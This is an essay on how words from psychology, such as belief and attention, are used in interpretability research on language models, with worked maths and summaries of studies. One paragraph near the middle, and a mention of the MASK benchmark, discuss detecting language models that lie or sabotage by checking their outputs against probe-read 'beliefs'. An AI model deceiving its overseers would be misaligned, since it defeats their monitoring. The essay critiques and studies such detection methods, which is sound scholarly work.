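# Belief, representation and attention in cognitive science and in interpretability research

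## Words borrowed from the study of minds, and how an argument can turn on them

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks, especially the large language models behind chatbots. They take much of their vocabulary from psychology and the philosophy of mind, writing that a model attends to a word, represents a fact or believes a statement. Each of these words also has a technical meaning in machine learning, usually a narrow one that a researcher can state as a formula or a procedure. An argument can start with the narrow meaning and end with the broader one from psychology or philosophy, although nobody has shown how the second follows from the first.

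In a well-known case from 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier to tell true statements from false ones. Its only input was the numbers that a large language model (LLM) computes internally while it processes a statement. Their paper was titled "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", and they described the project as extracting "the LLM's internal belief", as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. In simplified form, the argument is that the classifier can tell from these numbers whether a statement is true, so researchers can see what the model believes.

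*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how Azaria and Mitchell fed statements to two 32-layer models and recorded the internal numbers at five depths, from the sixteenth layer to the last. For each depth, they trained a classifier on statements about five topics, labelled true or false, and then tested it on a topic absent from its training data. Accuracy averaged between 71% and 83%, according to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024). The study therefore measured internal numbers, labels and how often the classifier's verdicts matched the labels, but not belief. The labels record a fact about the world, namely whether each statement is true, and the word "believes" appears only in the argument's conclusion.

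Later writers have taken the same step. The survey just mentioned concludes from the same accuracy figures that a model's internal states "can recognize" when the model is giving false information. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar classifier and infers that the model "is determining the truth" of a statement in its early to middle layers. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses the term "belief probes" for logistic regressions fitted to the model's internal numbers at the last token of each statement. Some papers are more careful. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), for example, warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

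### What a language model computes

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words, and the full set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. Given "The capital of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write a longer answer, a program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

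A language model turns text into a distribution through a series of layers, several dozen in a typical model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the process for readers from psychology. Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the sequence. This vector is called the token's hidden state at that layer, or in many papers its activation. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but never on later ones. The model computes its answer from the state at the last position after the final layer. Almost all current language models use this design, which is called the transformer.

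Since the whole thing is a computer program, researchers can record any hidden state, or overwrite it. A probe is a way of using the recordings: it is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. In the simplest kind, logistic regression, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w a vector of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p comes as close as possible to the labels. The vector w then marks a direction in the space of hidden states, with "true" towards one end and "false" towards the other. The language model itself stays exactly as it was. This is why a probe shows that information can be decoded from the states and does not show that the model uses it, a caution Laubrock repeats from earlier work.

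To steer a model, researchers replace an activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is a direction and α sets the size of the change, and observe how the output changes. Laubrock lists microstimulation, in which a neurophysiologist stimulates a small patch of brain tissue, as the nearest counterpart in neuroscience.

### Equivocation and the substitution test

An equivocation is an argument that looks valid only because a word changes meaning partway through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stock example: death is the end of life, and the end of life is happiness, so death is happiness. "End" means finish in the first premise and purpose in the second. With those meanings written out, the premises are "the finish of life is death" and "the purpose of life is happiness", which don't imply that death is happiness.

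The substitution test consists of replacing each disputed word in an argument with its stated definition and checking whether the conclusion still follows. In the claim about the probe, the disputed word is "believes", which has at least two definitions to try.

An operational definition defines a term by the procedure that measures it. Under such a definition, "the model believes the statement" might mean "the probe's output for the statement is above one half". The argument would then be that a probe reads truth from the hidden states, so researchers can see for which statements the probe's output is above one half. This conclusion follows, but it is uninformative because anyone who has a probe can see its output.

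The other definition comes from philosophy, where belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition. To believe that it is raining is, roughly, to take it to be true that it is raining, in a way that shapes what one says and does. Under this definition, the argument is that because a probe reads truth from the hidden states, researchers can see which statements the model takes to be true in a way that shapes what it says and does. The premise doesn't establish any effect on what the model says or does, since the probe may have found a pattern that no later layer uses.

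The conclusion is therefore trivial on one reading and does not follow on the other. The original sentence seemed both well supported and informative because a reader could take the support from one reading and the information from the other. The test reveals a missing premise, something like "whatever lets a classifier separate truths from falsehoods is a state the model uses as its view of the matter", but does not settle whether language models have beliefs. Researchers can argue for that premise or run experiments on it. Williams and colleagues describe how philosophers raised this point about use and experimenters later responded by intervening on the hidden states.

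A borrowed word with two meanings does not cause equivocation when the context makes clear which one is intended. *Part Two*, a textbook chapter on clarifying arguments from University of Minnesota Libraries, gives the example of "love" in a parable of Lincoln's, where nobody supposes that people love liberty romantically. "Probe" is another such word, since to a psychologist it means a test stimulus or a test trial. According to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), researchers in language processing have long used cognitive-sounding terms, and they widely understand some of them to have nothing to do with cognition.

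An open analogy is also harmless, and can be useful. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), which is otherwise severely critical of the field's language, gives the example of reward. Behaviourist studies of learning in the early twentieth century influenced a family of learning algorithms. Neuroscientists later used those algorithms to explain the firing of dopamine neurons as an error signal, the difference between predicted and received reward. The shared words suggested a hypothesis about the brain, which then had to be tested against recordings of neurons, and nobody offered the word "reward" as evidence for it.

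Operational definitions are also fine as long as their author keeps to them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, counts a model as believing something when its answers to a range of related questions agree. Under that definition, "the model lied" means "the model stated something that contradicts the answer it gives consistently elsewhere", which is a substantial finding whatever one thinks about machine minds. The paper also reports that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, and counts this as support for treating beliefs as a valid object of study. Under the paper's definition, though, this shows only that larger models give consistent answers more often. Concluding that they have beliefs in any richer sense takes a further argument, and the paper grants that the question is open.

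Keeping to a definition is harder than it sounds. Laubrock takes more care than most, listing "false friends" between psychology and machine learning in a table and stating how the paper will use each one. "Attention" will mean only the transformer mechanism, and "representation" will mean activations read with probes. Yet Laubrock writes in the same paper's introduction that a model whose answers differ from its representations "knows something but says something else". The table has no entry for "knows". Under the paper's own definition of "representation", the sentence should describe a model whose answers differ from what a classifier can decode from its activations, and a sceptic would want an argument that this amounts to knowing.

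LaCroix and colleagues describe how speakers benefit from a term's everyday associations and then retreat to its technical definition when someone objects. They hold that this can happen without any intent to deceive. The charge of equivocation is narrower. It concerns whether a conclusion follows, and a sincere author can equivocate too.

### How machine learning came by the words

When a young science lacks names for what it finds, its practitioners can coin new terms or take them from neighbouring fields. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the cognitive neuroscientist Anna Nobre call the second practice "conceptual borrowing". In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), they argue that a borrowed term stays linked to the concepts of its original field and brings those associations into the new one. Artificial intelligence borrowed heavily from psychology and neuroscience,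 taking terms such as "neuron", "synapse", "memory", "stimulus", "learning" and "attention". Floridi and Nobre add that once people speak of machine learning, it becomes natural to wonder whether machines learn in the sense that animals do.

The field's name, "artificial intelligence", was borrowed in the same way. Floridi and Nobre call it a marketing move, and John McCarthy, who coined it, said in a 1973 debate that he had needed money for a summer study in 1956. But he also wanted the name to state the field's long-term goal, human-level intelligence. He had earlier agreed to call a collection of papers "Automata Studies" because his co-editor, Claude Shannon, found "artificial intelligence" too flashy, and he was disappointed when the papers that came in were about automata. After that he resolved to fly no more "false flags". A name that states a goal is honest enough on a grant application,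 but it misleads people who read it as a description of what the programs already do.

Meanwhile, psychologists and neuroscientists were borrowing terms from computing and information theory, including encoding, decoding, channel, capacity, filtering and signal-to-noise ratio. Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology*, the 1967 book that launched the discipline under that name, compared the psychologist's task to finding out how a computer has been programmed. Floridi and Nobre think this borrowing in both directions has led one side to describe computers as brains with psychological properties and the other to describe brains as biological computers.

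The term "decoding" went from information theory into neuroscience, where it came to mean working out what information a pattern of brain activity carries. Brain-imaging researchers built classifiers to do this, and *Understanding Large Language Models* recounts that these classifiers heavily inspired the linear probes that interpretability researchers now fit to hidden states. When a paper on brains and a paper on language models both report having decoded a representation, the shared wording is therefore poor evidence that the two systems are alike, because much of it comes from copying.

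In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the classic attack on naming parts of a program after the abilities they are meant to have. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes the paper at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. McDermott argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He proposed calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

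*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the reasoning website Read the Sequences, includes another of McDermott's examples. Programs of the period stored knowledge as linked, labelled nodes, so a node HAPPINESS might have an "is a" link to a node STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second node G1073 doesn't change how the program runs, but the program now contains the claim that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious".

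The substitution test descends from this renaming, but it replaces the name with a definition instead of McDermott's blank symbol. Like the blank symbol, the definition shows how much of an impression came from the name, but it also shows what is left without it. For the probe, that is a classifier that does better than chance on topics it wasn't trained on, which is more than an empty HAPPINESS node would leave.

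One defence of these words is that they are shorthand and the experts know it. Mitchell grants, for instance, that IBM's scientists knew their Watson system did not read as people do. But she replies that shorthand misleads the public and the press, and can also influence how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. Her claim about experts is a psychological conjecture, for which she offers no experiment. Floridi and Nobre close with the example of horsepower, which suggests that the defence works when a term has an agreed measure. James Watt measured what a draft horse could do and fixed the unit at 550 foot-pounds per second. Engineers kept to that definition, and nobody takes the word to mean that an engine resembles a horse. Interpretability researchers have no agreed measure of belief.

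To lie, on the usual philosophical account, is to assert something one does not believe, so a lie detector for language models needs a way to find out what the model believes. Williams and colleagues write that a key strategy has been to identify a model's "beliefs" from its internal states and look for mismatches with its output. Developers hope that this kind of monitoring will expose deception or sabotage before they release a system. But if "belief" means only the probe's output, a mismatch is just a disagreement between the model and a classifier, and the classifier may be wrong. The accuracies reported for Azaria and Mitchell's probe imply that it misclassified roughly 17 to 29 of every hundred statements. If a model asserted a true statement that the probe had misclassified as false, it would be wrongly flagged as lying.

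## What attention means in psychology and in a transformer

Psychologists were already arguing about what "attention" means when machine learning researchers adopted the word. Its best-known definition is William James's, from 1890. James thought everyone knows what attention is. He described it as the mind taking hold of one object or train of thought, "in clear and vivid form", when it could have taken up others, and neglecting some things to cope better with others. This describes attention from the inside, and cognitive scientists have largely given up introspection as a method, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They needed ways to observe attention in people's behavior.

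### Filters, cues and selection for action

In 1953 Colin Cherry played two streams of speech through headphones, one into each ear, and asked listeners to repeat one of them aloud. Listeners in such experiments could do this but reported little of the other stream beyond basic features such as pitch. Donald Broadbent proposed in 1958 that hearing has a limited capacity, and that a filter protects it by blocking the unattended stream before the brain works out what the words mean. A year later Neville Moray found that a listener's own name, spoken into the ignored ear, could capture attention, which should not happen if the filter lets no words through. Anne Treisman therefore suggested that the filter only weakens the unattended stream, as Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) recount in *From Cognition to Computation*. Others placed the filter later, at the stage where the listener decides what to respond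 to.

People can also attend to something without looking at it. Psychologists call this covert attention, as opposed to overt attention, in which the eyes move towards the object. Michael Posner's cueing experiments in the 1970s measured covert attention. Subjects stared at a central point while a cue, such as an arrow, indicated where a target would probably appear. A correct cue improved their performance and a wrong one worsened it, compared with an uninformative cue. Their eyes had not moved, so the difference must have come from how the brain processed the image. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, reports that neurons responding to the attended place typically fire 20–30% more. Lindsay defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources", which generalises Broadbent's idea.

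In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, the philosopher Wayne Wu claims that if a subject selects something to guide a response, the subject attends to it. Cherry's listeners selected a voice in order to repeat it, and Posner's subjects selected a place in order to report what appeared there. The condition does not depend on limited capacity, since a donkey between two identical bales of hay may see both perfectly well but still has to pick one to walk to. Not every kind of selection is attention, because the retina responds only to certain wavelengths of light and nobody calls that attending.

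Denis Buehler objects that people sometimes select things without attending to them. Someone who has just spotted one target in a rapid stream of images often misses the next, a lapse called the attentional blink. Yet in one experiment, subjects could still judge during the blink which of two groups of circles had the larger average size. Wu replies that the experimenters ruled out only focused attention, and that the subjects were using distributed attention, which covers a whole group at once. This reply fits the experimenters' own description, but it also shows that the condition is hard to refute, because whenever someone selects a thing for a task without one form of attention, a defender can say that they used another.

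### The dispute over the concept

Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *No one knows what attention is*, advise psychologists to study particular selection processes and stop using "attention" as the name of a system. They point out that textbooks apply the word to abilities as different as searching a scene, doing two tasks at once and staying alert for a rare event, which no single mechanism is likely to explain. They also object that psychologists use "attention" both for what needs explaining and for what explains it, so that "she noticed the target because she attended to it" only appears to give a cause. Finally, they doubt that attention can be separated from neighbouring concepts, citing a debate, now in its fifth decade, over whether the posterior parietal cortex, a brain region, guides attention or reflects the intention to act.

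Britt Anderson made a similar case in 2011 and stood by it in *Stop Paying Attention to Attention* (2021). Anderson argues that treating attention as a thing misleads psychologists into thinking they have an explanation and distracts them from looking for the real causes. Rosenholtz argues in *Visual Attention in Crisis* that perceptual processes better explain many of the phenomena that researchers attribute to attention. Anderson, Rosenholtz and Wu all appeared at *Attention* (2024), a Vision Sciences Society symposium on whether the field was in crisis.

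Wu thinks the experiments have more in common than the critics think, because in each one a subject must select a target to respond as instructed. But in a lecture, *Does Anyone Know What Attention Is?*, Wu also holds that attention is an effect and not a cause, which concedes much of the complaint about circular explanations. Anyone who compares a transformer with "human attention" therefore has to say which account of it they mean.

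### From translation to transformers

Machine learning's use of the word "attention" for this mechanism goes back to translation. Early neural translation systems had an encoder, which compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a decoder, which wrote the translation from that vector. They did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a system that kept a vector for every source word instead. Before writing each new word, its decoder computed a weight for every source word and took the weighted sum of the vectors. The new system scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for the older design trained on the same sentences. Its performance also held up on sentences of 50 words or more.

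Bahdanau and colleagues compared their mechanism with the fixed-length vector and with word alignment, the established practice of matching each word of a translation to a word in the source. A strict alignment of "the man" with "l'homme" pairs "the" with "l'", although the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun. Their mechanism takes a weighted sum, which can draw on both words. The paper's main terms are "searching" and "aligning", and it uses "attention" as an intuitive description of what the decoder does. In an account reproduced by Turing Post, Bahdanau later recalled that the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, in which the eyes move back and forth between the two texts. Human gaze therefore influenced the invention through a memory from school rather than through a psychological theory. Bahdanau had called the system RNNSearch, and Yoshua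 Bengio added the term "attention" in one of the final rounds of editing.

Three years later, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Earlier networks had used attention alongside recurrence, in which a network reads a text word by word and updates a running state. The transformer dropped recurrence and relied on self-attention, which computes a representation of each token using other tokens in the text. Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with the standard alternatives, recurrent and convolutional layers, on how much computation each needs, how much of it can run in parallel, and how many steps a signal takes between distant words. The comparison does not involve human attention. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on transformers describes the label "attention" as potentially misleading and the design as not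 directly inspired by cognitive science.

### What one attention head computes

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's hidden state by three matrices set during training, which gives each token three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head only multiplies and adds numbers, but Zhao and colleagues helpfully compare queries to questions and keys to the places where the model looks up answers.

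To compute its output for one token, the head takes that token's query q and scores it against the key k of every token j within reach:

s_j = (q · k_j) / √d

The dot product q · k_j is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and d is the number of entries in each. In a model that writes text, the head keeps later tokens out of reach by setting their scores to minus infinity. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

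a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

output = a_1 v_1 + … + a_n v_n

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Suppose a head is computing its output for "slept" in "The cat slept". Let d be 64, as in Vaswani and colleagues' basic model, and let the three dot products be 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be a single number instead of a vector.

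| Token | Scaled score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| cat | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| slept | 0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |

The output is the sum of the last column, about 0.74. "The" has by far the largest weight but contributes least because its value is small. A token's contribution depends on both its weight and the value that the weight multiplies. Researchers have since tested how far such weights explain a model's outputs.

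The example also shows why the formula divides by √d. Without the division, "The" would get 99.97% of the weight. Dot products tend to be larger when the vectors have more entries. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large dot products make the network hard to train, because small changes in the scores then barely change the weights.

### How far the two kinds match

On Broadbent's account, people need attention because they cannot process everything. In one experiment, viewers counted basketball passes in a video, and half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. A transformer head, by contrast, scores every token within reach, however many there are. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attention in transformers is not a solution to a processing limit. If anything, it creates one, because when every query is compared with every key, a text of 1,000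 tokens requires a million scores per head, and doubling the text quadruples the number. Tokens do compete in one sense, since the softmax function makes the weights add up to 1 and one token's weight can rise only if others fall, but this would be true however much computing power was available.

People searching for a red E among red Fs and green Es take longer with each added letter, as if they were checking the letters one by one. They spot a lone green E among red ones immediately, so human selection is not always serial. A transformer runs its layers in sequence and writes its output one token at a time, but each layer processes all the tokens of an input in parallel, which was one reason for the design. An attention head therefore does not move from word to word as a reader's gaze does.

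A transformer also has many attention heads. The encoder in Vaswani and colleagues' model had eight in each of its six layers, so it computed 48 sets of weights for every token. One head may give a noun 0.9 of the weight while another gives it 0.01. The statement "the model attends to the noun" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the head, the layer and the token whose output the head is computing. People can divide their attention too, but subjects who memorise a list of words while doing a second task recall fewer of them. The eight heads in a transformer layer each work with shorter vectors, so together they take about as much computation as one full-sized head.

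Wu's account requires a subject who does the attending. Machine learning researchers often write that one token attends to another, but a token is only a piece of text. The whole model is a better candidate, though Zhao and colleagues rule it out because, they say, transformers have no inherent cognitive states. They assert this more than they argue for it. Wu is willing to credit bees with attention because they respond selectively to a cued place, although they lack the neocortex that primate researchers mostly study. To apply that standard to a language model, researchers would study its behaviour under different instructions to find out whether it selects a target in order to carry out a task. They could run the same test on a network without attention heads.

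Instructions and goals direct much of human attention, and Lindsay finds self-attention less like biological attention in this respect than the 2014 translation model was. In that model, the weights depended on the decoder's state, and so on what it was about to write. In self-attention, the words of a text modify one another's vectors, with no obvious top-down control. Lindsay suggests that the closest counterpart in psychology may be priming, as when people recognise "doctor" faster after reading "hospital". The contrast is weaker for a chatbot, because its instructions are part of the text and affect the hidden states of later tokens, and hence their queries and weights. But the weights can change with the instructions without selecting information in order to act on them.

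Attention in psychology and attention in a transformer both clearly involve weighting that depends on context. A cue changes how the brain processes an unchanged image, and the surrounding words change how much weight an attention head gives to an unchanged word. The similarity is real but loose, because it does not explain why the weighting happens or what uses the result.

### Reading times and attention weights

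*Eye Gaze and Self-attention* (Bensemann, Peng and colleagues, 2022) tested whether transformers give more attention weight to the words that readers look at longest, using 31 versions of 11 transformer models and six sets of eye-tracking data. It compared each word's share of the time readers spent looking at the sentence with its share of the attention weight in each layer, averaged over all heads and tokens. The two measures correlated, and in about two-thirds of cases the correlation was strongest in the first layer. For one version of BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, the first-layer correlation was 0.82 on an Agatha Christie novel, where 1 means that the two measures ranked the words identically. Larger versions of a model did not match readers better than smaller ones.

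Sentence length probably explains part of this agreement. In a five-word sentence, the average word gets a fifth of the reading time and a fifth of the attention weight, and in a twenty-word sentence it gets a twentieth of each. Bensemann and colleagues pooled words from sentences of different lengths, which by itself raises the correlation between the two measures. They removed one-word sentences because both shares were always 1, but other short sentences have a milder version of the same effect. When they computed the shares within paragraphs instead, many of the correlations became much weaker.

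The correlation between BERT's weights and people's gaze also depended on the reading task. In one dataset, the same twelve people read under different instructions. The correlation was 0.72 when the comprehension questions came after the text, and 0.32 when the question was on the screen and readers could look for the answer. It was therefore weakest when people were searching for an answer, which is a clear case of attention in Wu's sense.

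Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, went back to this dataset and gave the models instructions similar to the readers' own. BERT's first layer reached 0.69 for normal reading and 0.56 when readers were looking for a particular relation in the text. Llama 3.1-8B, a newer model that generates text from left to right, reached about 0.4 at best. Llama is also some seventy times larger than BERT, so the comparison cannot show whether its design is responsible. Further training on the readers' task did not significantly raise the correlation in a study by Eberle, Brandl and colleagues, *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*

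Readers look longer at long and rare words, and BERT gives these words more weight, but this explains only part of the match between BERT's attention and readers' eye movements. When Mouratidi and Poesio predicted eye movements from word length, frequency, grammatical role and predictability, adding BERT's attention weights still improved the predictions.

The subtitle of Bensemann and colleagues' paper, "How Humans and Transformers Attend Words in Sentences", uses the verb "attend" for both humans and transformers. In terms of what was measured, people look longer at certain words, and the value vectors of those words get larger average weights in the models' early layers. Bensemann and colleagues hoped to save computation by using a model of human eye movements as a filter, so that a transformer would not have to compute weights for every pair of tokens. This filter would resemble Broadbent's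 and would come before the mechanism already called "attention".

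## Whether attention weights show what a model relied on

Researchers can read attention weights directly from a model and colour each word of a text by its weight. The resulting heat map seems to show which words the model focused on. For example, a classifier that judged one film review negative gave a high weight to "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". That weight may not show that the model attended to the word, or that the word mattered to the verdict.

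If "attended to" has its technical meaning, the first step only repeats the premise. The second step then infers that the word influenced the verdict because it had a large share in a weighted sum. This doesn't follow, because the word may have a small value vector, like "The" in "The cat slept", and later parts of the network may not use its contribution or may cancel it. If "attended to" has its psychological meaning, the first step is the one that doesn't follow. On Wayne Wu's account, a subject attends to something by selecting it to guide a response, so whatever the model attended to would matter to its verdict. But a high weight does not show that the model selected the word to guide its response. The argument looks sound because each step holds under one of the two meanings.

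The film review comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which started a dispute about this inference. Jain and Wallace thought many papers relied on the inference, often without stating it, and admitted that one of the two researchers had done so too.

### The 2019 dispute

In most of Jain and Wallace's classifiers, a recurrent network processed the text in both directions and produced a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer computed one weight per word, and a final layer turned the weighted sum of the hidden states into a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

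They compared the weights with two such measures. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the input for a word changes slightly, and the leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.3 with the leave-one-out scores. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the correlations were only about 0.1. The two measures usually agreed better with each other than with the weights.

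Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. When they shuffled the weights of the "waste" review at random, the output typically moved by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but barely change the prediction. For the same review, they found a set that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output of 0.01, a confident negative. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction. In some cases, changing the weights did change the output, as with positive diagnoses of diabetes from hospital records, where a few words reliably indicate the disease.

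In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a classifier's largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and checked whether the decision changed. Removing the largest weight nearly always had more effect than removing a random one. But in recurrent models that weighted whole sentences, removing the largest weight left the decision unchanged for roughly 85–91% of documents, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight. Redundancy probably explains part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it, so the model may have used the sentence whose weight was removed even if the decision stayed the same.

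Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one at a time until the decision changed, in order of either largest weight or largest gradient. In every model whose hidden states drew on neighbouring words, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order did. The weights were thus a noisy guide to importance, and the gradients were a better one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence from correlations but not from adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each text, in a model whose other parts had been trained with the original weights. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust to reproduce a single output. Finding weights that do so is therefore unsurprising, and it does not show that any trained model would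 compute them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with uniform weights, the same for every word. On two sets of news texts, these models did almost as well as the ordinary ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both sets because they couldn't help settle the question. Next they trained whole models to imitate an ordinary model's predictions while computing very different weights. Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes every word in isolation, to test whether the weights emphasize useful words. The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

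| Model | Film reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.902 | 0.775 |
| Model with uniform weights | 0.879 | 0.706 |
| Adversarial model | 0.905 | 0.690 |
| Simple network with the ordinary model's weights | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Simple network with uniform weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Simple network with the adversarial model's weights | 0.700 | 0.503 |

On film reviews, then, a fully trained model can match the original's performance with very different weights, which confirms part of what Jain and Wallace claimed. But the original weights are not arbitrary, because they helped a second network that had learned nothing from the first except those weights. The adversarial weights mostly did not. (In a third task, telling apart two kinds of anaemia, they worked as well as the originals.)

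Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention offers "an explanation", not "the explanation", so finding another set of weights does not refute the first. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They agree that their results should make people hesitate to treat attention weights as the one faithful explanation.

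Much of this disagreement is about what "mattered" means. A vote for a candidate who wins by thousands counts towards the total but does not decide the election. Similarly, the weight on "waste" entered the calculation even if other weights would have led to the same verdict. A heat map usually suggests the stronger claim that the verdict was due to the highlighted word, and Jain and Wallace's results count against that claim.

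### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

These experiments mostly used recurrent classifiers with one or two attention layers, and Serrano and Smith point out that self-attention and multiple heads might behave differently. The scoring formula seems to make little difference, since Jain and Wallace got similar results with the scaled dot product that transformers use. The processing before the attention layer made a large difference. When each hidden state came from a single word, the correlation between weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith found that in models like this, weights indicated importance about as well as gradients, or better.

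A recurrent network can spread information from one word across the hidden states of many others, so the vector for "waste" may hold a summary of the whole review. Transformers have the same problem from the second layer onwards, because attention in the first layer has already mixed information from different tokens. A high weight in a late layer applies to the vector at a position in the text, and little of the information in that vector may come from the word there.

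Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a simplified transformer, a one-layer classifier with several attention heads. They derived formulas for the explanations that different methods produce for this classifier, and showed that the attention weights can differ considerably from the rest. In one review, the weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, and no other method did. Weights are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against a classification. Lopardo and colleagues prefer the other methods, but cite findings that these often give conflicting results. This weakens Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients, because gradients are not known to be correct either.

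Weights can also be nearly the same when the outcome differs. Language models told not to use a certain word sometimes use it anyway, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared the weights in failures and successes. The forbidden word in the instruction got an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and "Do not" got 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads, so the weights in a few decisive heads could still have differed. The paper calls weights a "routing" signal rather than a direct indicator of what information a model uses.

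### Attention sinks

Attention weights don't reliably show what a model relied on. In large language models, much of the weight goes to the first token, which is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this token received 46.7% of the weight averaged over all layers, and 83% in one layer, according to a measurement cited in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 80% for the much larger Llama 405B on a typical prompt.

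Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, although others had noticed it before. They wanted models to process endless text, and to save memory they kept the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. This failed badly as soon as the first tokens dropped out. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with the last 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the last 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but it hardly mattered which ones.

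Xiao and colleagues attribute the high attention weight on the first token to the softmax function. A head's weights must add up to one, so the head has to assign weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Every later token can attend to the first one, which makes it a convenient place for the excess weight.

Attention sinks complicate the obvious remedy for misleading weights, which is to delete a token and see how the output changes. Deleting the first tokens of the book disrupts the model's output because the weight they absorbed goes to other tokens. The test would therefore rank them among the most important tokens in the book, although their content was almost irrelevant.

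Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the model Gemma 7B that puts its weight on an apostrophe when one has just occurred and on the first token otherwise. The first token has the smallest value vector, so a large weight on it adds almost nothing to the output, and the head is in effect switched off until an apostrophe appears. Barbero and colleagues argue that such idle states are useful because every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and too much blending would make the hidden states alike. When they changed a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' states changed much more if the marker at the beginning of the text was missing.

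*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives the clearest explanation of why softmax leads to sinks. The proof concerns an artificial task similar to that of the apostrophe head. At a trigger token, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens, and everywhere else it must output zero. If the model gave noticeable weight to ordinary tokens away from the trigger, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output close to zero. But the model needs the same value vectors to compute the average at the trigger. A single-layer model can therefore solve the task only by putting nearly all the weight on the first token whenever it must output zero. For deeper models, Ran-Milo proves only that a sink must occur in at least one layer at some position. If the weights do not have to add up to one, a model can solve the task exactly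 without a sink.

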